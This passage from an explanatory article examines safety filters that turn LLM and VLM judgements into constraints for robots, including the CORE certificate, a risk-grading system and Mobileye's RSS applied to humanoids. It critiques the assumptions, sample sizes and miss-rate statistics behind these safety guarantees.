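A separate benchmark tested the LLM on more than 50 constraints. When the researchers asked for one constraint at a time, it found 99 per cent of the real ones, but 40 per cent of those it proposed were unnecessary. When they asked for the whole list at once, it found 78 per cent of the real ones, and 71 per cent of those it proposed were unnecessary.

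Finding 99 per cent is a strong result, but Brunke and colleagues had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. The benchmark was also small. Even a perfect score on 50 constraints would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of nearly 6 per cent. In the robot experiments, they asked the LLM about each spatial relationship several times and took the majority answer. This reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the LLM makes every time.

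The filter also worked with learned controllers in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study, people moved 132 bottles per hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the extra constraints did not slow them down. But everything in these scenes stood still except the object in the gripper. If someone slid the laptop across the table, the forbidden region would be in the wrong place.

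### CORE and the wet-floor sign

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots that have no map of their surroundings. Every few seconds, a VLM examines an image from the robot's camera and lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators. ON(floor) marks the floor as safe to drive on, and NEAR(desk) marks the desk itself as an obstacle. AROUND(wet floor sign) forbids the area around the sign, and BETWEEN(cones) can close the gaps in a line of cones.

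A second model finds the matching pixels in the image. The robot uses its depth camera to place them on a grid of 20 cm squares and counts how often it has observed each square as safe or unsafe. A square belongs to the safe set if at least half of those observations were safe. The barrier function h is the robot's distance from the edge of the set, and the robot may approach the edge at up to 0.25h metres per second, which is 0.25 m/s at a distance of 1 m.

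Standing still satisfies the barrier condition anywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has a permitted command there. But the set changes as new images arrive. If the VLM recognised a wet floor only after the robot had driven onto it, h would jump from positive to negative and the guarantee would fail. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that no update makes the robot's current position unsafe, which means the robot must detect each hazard before reaching it. They then calculate how likely the robot is to do so.

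The calculation uses a detection function m(r), a cautious estimate of the probability that one new look detects an unsafe region at distance r. If looks are independent, the chance that k looks all miss the region is (1 − m)ᵏ. When m is 0.75, one look misses it 25 per cent of the time, and three looks all miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time.

To cover a whole journey, the theorem uses a danger score:

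score = c/(r + ℓ)

Here r is the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe region, and c and ℓ are positive constants. With the paper's values of c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, the score is about 0.24 at 4 m, 1 at 0.9 m, and 10 when the robot reaches the region. The theorem states that if the robot takes enough looks to keep the expected score at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ, the probability that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ.

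The proof uses Ville's inequality, which implies, for example, that a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching £10. Similarly, if the robot keeps its expected score at 1, the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 10 per cent. The theorem adds the other term, γ, to the total risk. This is the share of situations in which the detection function is too optimistic, perhaps because the VLM never recognises a certain kind of hazard.

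Ravichandran and colleagues estimated the detection function from 100 images of their experimental settings. The VLM identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85 per cent of cases, and they lowered this figure to 75 per cent to allow for sampling error. They assumed that the robot would travel at up to 0.35 m/s, take about three seconds per look and get three looks in 4 m. From these figures they derived a certificate that at least 90 per cent of journeys would be safe.

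This certificate depends on generous assumptions. The main text reserves a third of the permitted risk for situations that the VLM cannot handle, but the appendix sets this share, γ, to zero and calls this choice "not conservative". If the VLM always failed in a quarter of situations and always succeeded in the rest, the certificate would cover only 75 per cent of journeys.

The assumed time per look is also too short. The appendix reports an average of 4.4 seconds for the VLM alone. A robot moving at 0.35 m/s covers 4 m in 11.4 seconds, which is enough time for two complete looks instead of three. If looks are independent, the chance that every look misses a hazard rises from 1.6 to 6.3 per cent. A slower VLM that the researchers tested took 26.6 seconds, during which the robot would travel more than 9 m.

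CORE was tested in 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller would have driven it somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones or too close to a forklift. In the other half, the route was safe, so any intervention by the filter would have been a mistake.

| Source of the constraints | Safe trials completed | Unsafe trials prevented |
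|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE's VLM, while driving | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| An LLM, before the robot set off | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

All four versions used the same method to correct commands, and that method caused none of the failures, so the differences came from the constraints it received. In one failed hospital trial, the VLM listed a rubbish bin and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe, but left out a clearly visible wet-floor sign. The robot stayed inside its calculated safe set, which included the wet floor. Ravichandran and colleagues report that in such failures the VLM gave the right constraints on later looks, but too late. Repeated looks can therefore help if the robot leaves enough time for them.

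CORE prevented unsafe behaviour in 28 of the 30 unsafe trials. The researchers treat this as support for their 90 per cent certificate, but at 95 per cent confidence it is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20 per cent. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe trials and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Most of the failures came from placing constraints in the wrong location or misidentifying objects. The detection function measures only whether the VLM names the right regions, so the certificate doesn't account for placement errors.

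### Grading risk instead of forbidding regions

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, argue that real risks don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe. A robot may need to keep farther from a person carrying a heavy box than from someone with empty hands. Their Continuous Risk Assessment system scores each object or person for kinetic energy, potential energy, heat and how severe contact would be. The severity of a kinetic risk is ½mv² divided by a reference energy, capped at 1. Below the cap, doubling the relative speed v quadruples the severity. Each object's overall score influences how the filter steers the robot away from it.

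Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the system in a simulated restaurant. If the software cannot match a lidar reading to anything in the camera image, it keeps the reading on the map as an ordinary obstacle, which is a useful default. But the scores still depend on learned estimates. The software estimates mass m from an object's size and appearance, and a box of books may look just like an empty one. Zheng and colleagues allow for this by using the upper end of an uncertainty range, which helps only if the range is wide enough. The four physical factors also don't represent conventions such as a line of cones that closes off a corridor.

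### What driving has that other robots may lack

Mobileye's argument for testing perception depends on agreed facts, such as whether there is a car ahead. A robot's semantic constraints also depend on judgements, such as how far the robot should stay from a wet-floor sign. Brunke and colleagues created the correct answers for their benchmark themselves, so some proposed rules they counted as wrong might be ones another household would want. A warehouse can settle many such questions with written site rules. Homes usually have none, so a developer who publishes an error rate for homes needs to state whose judgement it used.

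RSS can define responsibility because drivers already have rules about who gives way. A warehouse manager can similarly give forklifts priority over robots. But if a toddler runs into a robot carrying hot soup, no comparable rule determines what the robot was entitled to assume. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) notes that listing acceptable actions for every scenario, as RSS does, is difficult for robots in open-world environments. It proposes specifying backup actions that a person might take to avoid harm, and calls the resulting standard "safety modulo fault".

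Engineers could also learn a convention from behaviour. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used real driving data to learn how responsibility for avoiding collisions depends on the scene, and built the result into barrier constraints. Doing the same for homes would require recordings of many ordinary encounters between people and robots. Until there is an agreed convention, a developer can prove that a robot stays in its safe set but not that it is never to blame for an accident.

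A car can use both camera and radar to detect the vehicle ahead. Lidar can measure the shape of a wet-floor sign, but it cannot read the warning. Cars have the same problem with traffic lights, but for a robot that relies on semantic constraints, the problem affects much of the safety case. Some properties have a second physical signal. A force sensor in the wrist could weigh a cup to check whether it was full, and a thermal camera could detect a hot stove. Where no such signal exists, the only other check may be another model that uses the same images, and separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

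Car fleets can also supply far more data. Mobileye has access to recordings from billions of miles of driving, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues calibrated CORE on 100 images. A warehouse operator with hundreds of identical robots could collect useful data on its own site fairly quickly. Homes differ more from each other, so a low miss rate in one is weaker evidence of a low miss rate in the next.

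A car can usually reduce danger by braking. CORE's robot can also stop, and so can an arm holding a cup away from the laptop. But stopping is less helpful for an arm holding a lit candle under a balloon, and a humanoid robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. The safe set for such a robot must include only positions from which it can move safely, and the robot must detect hazards early enough to do so. A late detection that would only make a wheeled robot stop abruptly could leave a walking robot with no safe command.

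### Mobileye's humanoid robot

In January 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, a humanoid robot developer, for $900 million. Mobileye's company timeline now lists the acquisition under 2026. According to Calcalist's *Shashua on $900 million Mentee deal*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who wrote the RSS paper with Shammah, founded Mentee with Lior Wolf.

The announcement named RSS among the technologies that would provide a foundation for "defining, verifying, and enforcing safe behavior" in humanoids. It also said that robots near people need more than reactive collision avoidance because they must reason about movable objects and fragile surroundings. In a September blog post, however, Mobileye (2026) linked RSS to "automotive applications" and named no equivalent for humanoids. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* refers to "multiple formal safety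 models" in the company's systems. Neither the announcement nor the blog post defines a dangerous situation or a proper response for a humanoid, though Mobileye may be working on unpublished definitions.

The RSS distance rule would be easy to adapt. Suppose a robot is moving towards a standing person at 1.5 m/s. It responds within half a second, accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 2 m/s². The RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 1.9 m. But the formula doesn't determine whether the robot may carry a knife past that person or put a pan on a plastic chair.

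The robot's design also limits how much of Mobileye's argument for redundancy would transfer. Mobileye (2026) describes the robot's sensing as "camera-only", although its hands also have tactile sensing, according to the January announcement. The robot therefore has no radar-lidar channel to check what the cameras detect at a distance. It also has no fleet comparable to the more than 200 million vehicles built with Mobileye's chips by the end of 2024. According to the announcement, Mentee trains the robot only in simulation and aims for series production in 2028.

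Shashua told Calcalist that roads are highly structured and homes are not, while industrial sites are more like roads. He expects to sell humanoids for industry by 2028 and expects home robots to take longer. That order also makes sense for safety, because a factory operator can write site rules, keep people out of some areas and test the robot where it will work.

### Fifty hazards a day

If a robot encounters 50 hazards a day and its VLM misses 2 per cent of them, it misses one a day on average. The filter provides no protection against a missed hazard, though not every miss causes harm, since the robot may have no reason to go near the hazard.

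To miss only one hazard a year, the robot can fail in no more than one of 18,250 encounters, a miss rate of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 55,000 encounters without a miss, or about three years for one robot and 11 days for 100 robots. The encounters would also have to be representative. If most of them involved the same sign in the same corridor, the test would provide little evidence about how often the robot misses a spilled drink.

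A developer might add a second VLM and forbid any region that either model considers unsafe. If each model misses 2 per cent of hazards and the failures are independent, both miss only 0.04 per cent, or one hazard every 50 days. But if the second model misses half of the hazards that the first one misses, the pair misses 1 per cent, or one hazard every two days. That is half the rate for one model, but 25 times the rate if failures were independent. The robot would also have to obey unnecessary constraints from both models.

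### Practices for developers

A developer should state the conditions beside the guarantee. For the arm, it would be accurate to say that the gripper stays out of every region the system has marked as forbidden, provided it starts outside them and the arm moves as modelled. CORE's certificate would state that at least 90 per cent of journeys are safe, provided each look detects at least 75 per cent of hazards in every kind of situation, repeated looks fail independently, and the robot gets three looks before it reaches a hazard. A buyer could then ask whether those conditions hold in a particular hospital.

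Developers should judge errors by their effect on the safe set. If a VLM calls a wet-floor sign a warning board but still forbids the area around it, the mistake is harmless. If it names the sign correctly but the software places it a metre too far left, the robot may drive onto wet floor on one side (a miss) and avoid dry floor on the other (a ghost). Developers should report misses and ghosts separately, because a filter that forbids all movement would never miss a hazard. In CORE's simulated trials, noise in the depth measurements created ghost obstacles that blocked the robot on safe routes.

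Failure rates should be published with their sample sizes, including the number of different situations tested. CORE's 30 unsafe trials were six tasks, each repeated five times from different starting positions, so they are better evidence about those six hazards than about the many others in a hospital.

Multiplying miss rates is also unjustified without data on joint failures. For two models, this means counting the hazards that both miss. For one model that looks repeatedly, it means measuring how often a second look fails after the first has failed. If the first look misses 25 per cent of hazards, and each miss is followed by a 50 per cent chance of missing again, three looks miss 6.3 per cent of hazards, four times the figure for independent looks.

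Engineers also need to handle missed hazards separately from measurement noise, because a wider margin around a sign doesn't help if the robot never detects the sign. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore model failed detections separately from the position errors that measurement-robust barrier functions handle. Engineers can also choose a cautious default, such as keeping liquids away from any object the software cannot identify. This would cause more ghosts but protect against unfamiliar objects, as long as the software detects them.

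### Two readings of the precedent

Roboticists can use RSS as a model for making safety claims. Its assumptions are explicit, so critics could challenge them one at a time. The CORE paper likewise states the robot's speed, the time per look and the detection rate, so readers can check the certificate and find that the assumed time per look is shorter than the measured one.

RSS can also serve as a warning about how little such a proof covers. In CORE's simulated trials, the enforcement method never failed, even in the version that let the robot into every semantic hazard. A customer who hears that a robot is provably safe may assume that the proof includes recognising those hazards. The facts missing from RSS's proof are mostly ones that people can agree on and engineers can measure, but the developer of a learned filter may also have to establish which constraints are right.

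The robot-arm trials support both readings. The semantic filter prevented violations that a collision filter allowed, so a proof that the filter enforces its constraints is valuable when the constraints are right and the commands are unreliable. The proof does not reduce the risk from a hazard that the model has missed, so a developer needs separate evidence of how often the model misses hazards.
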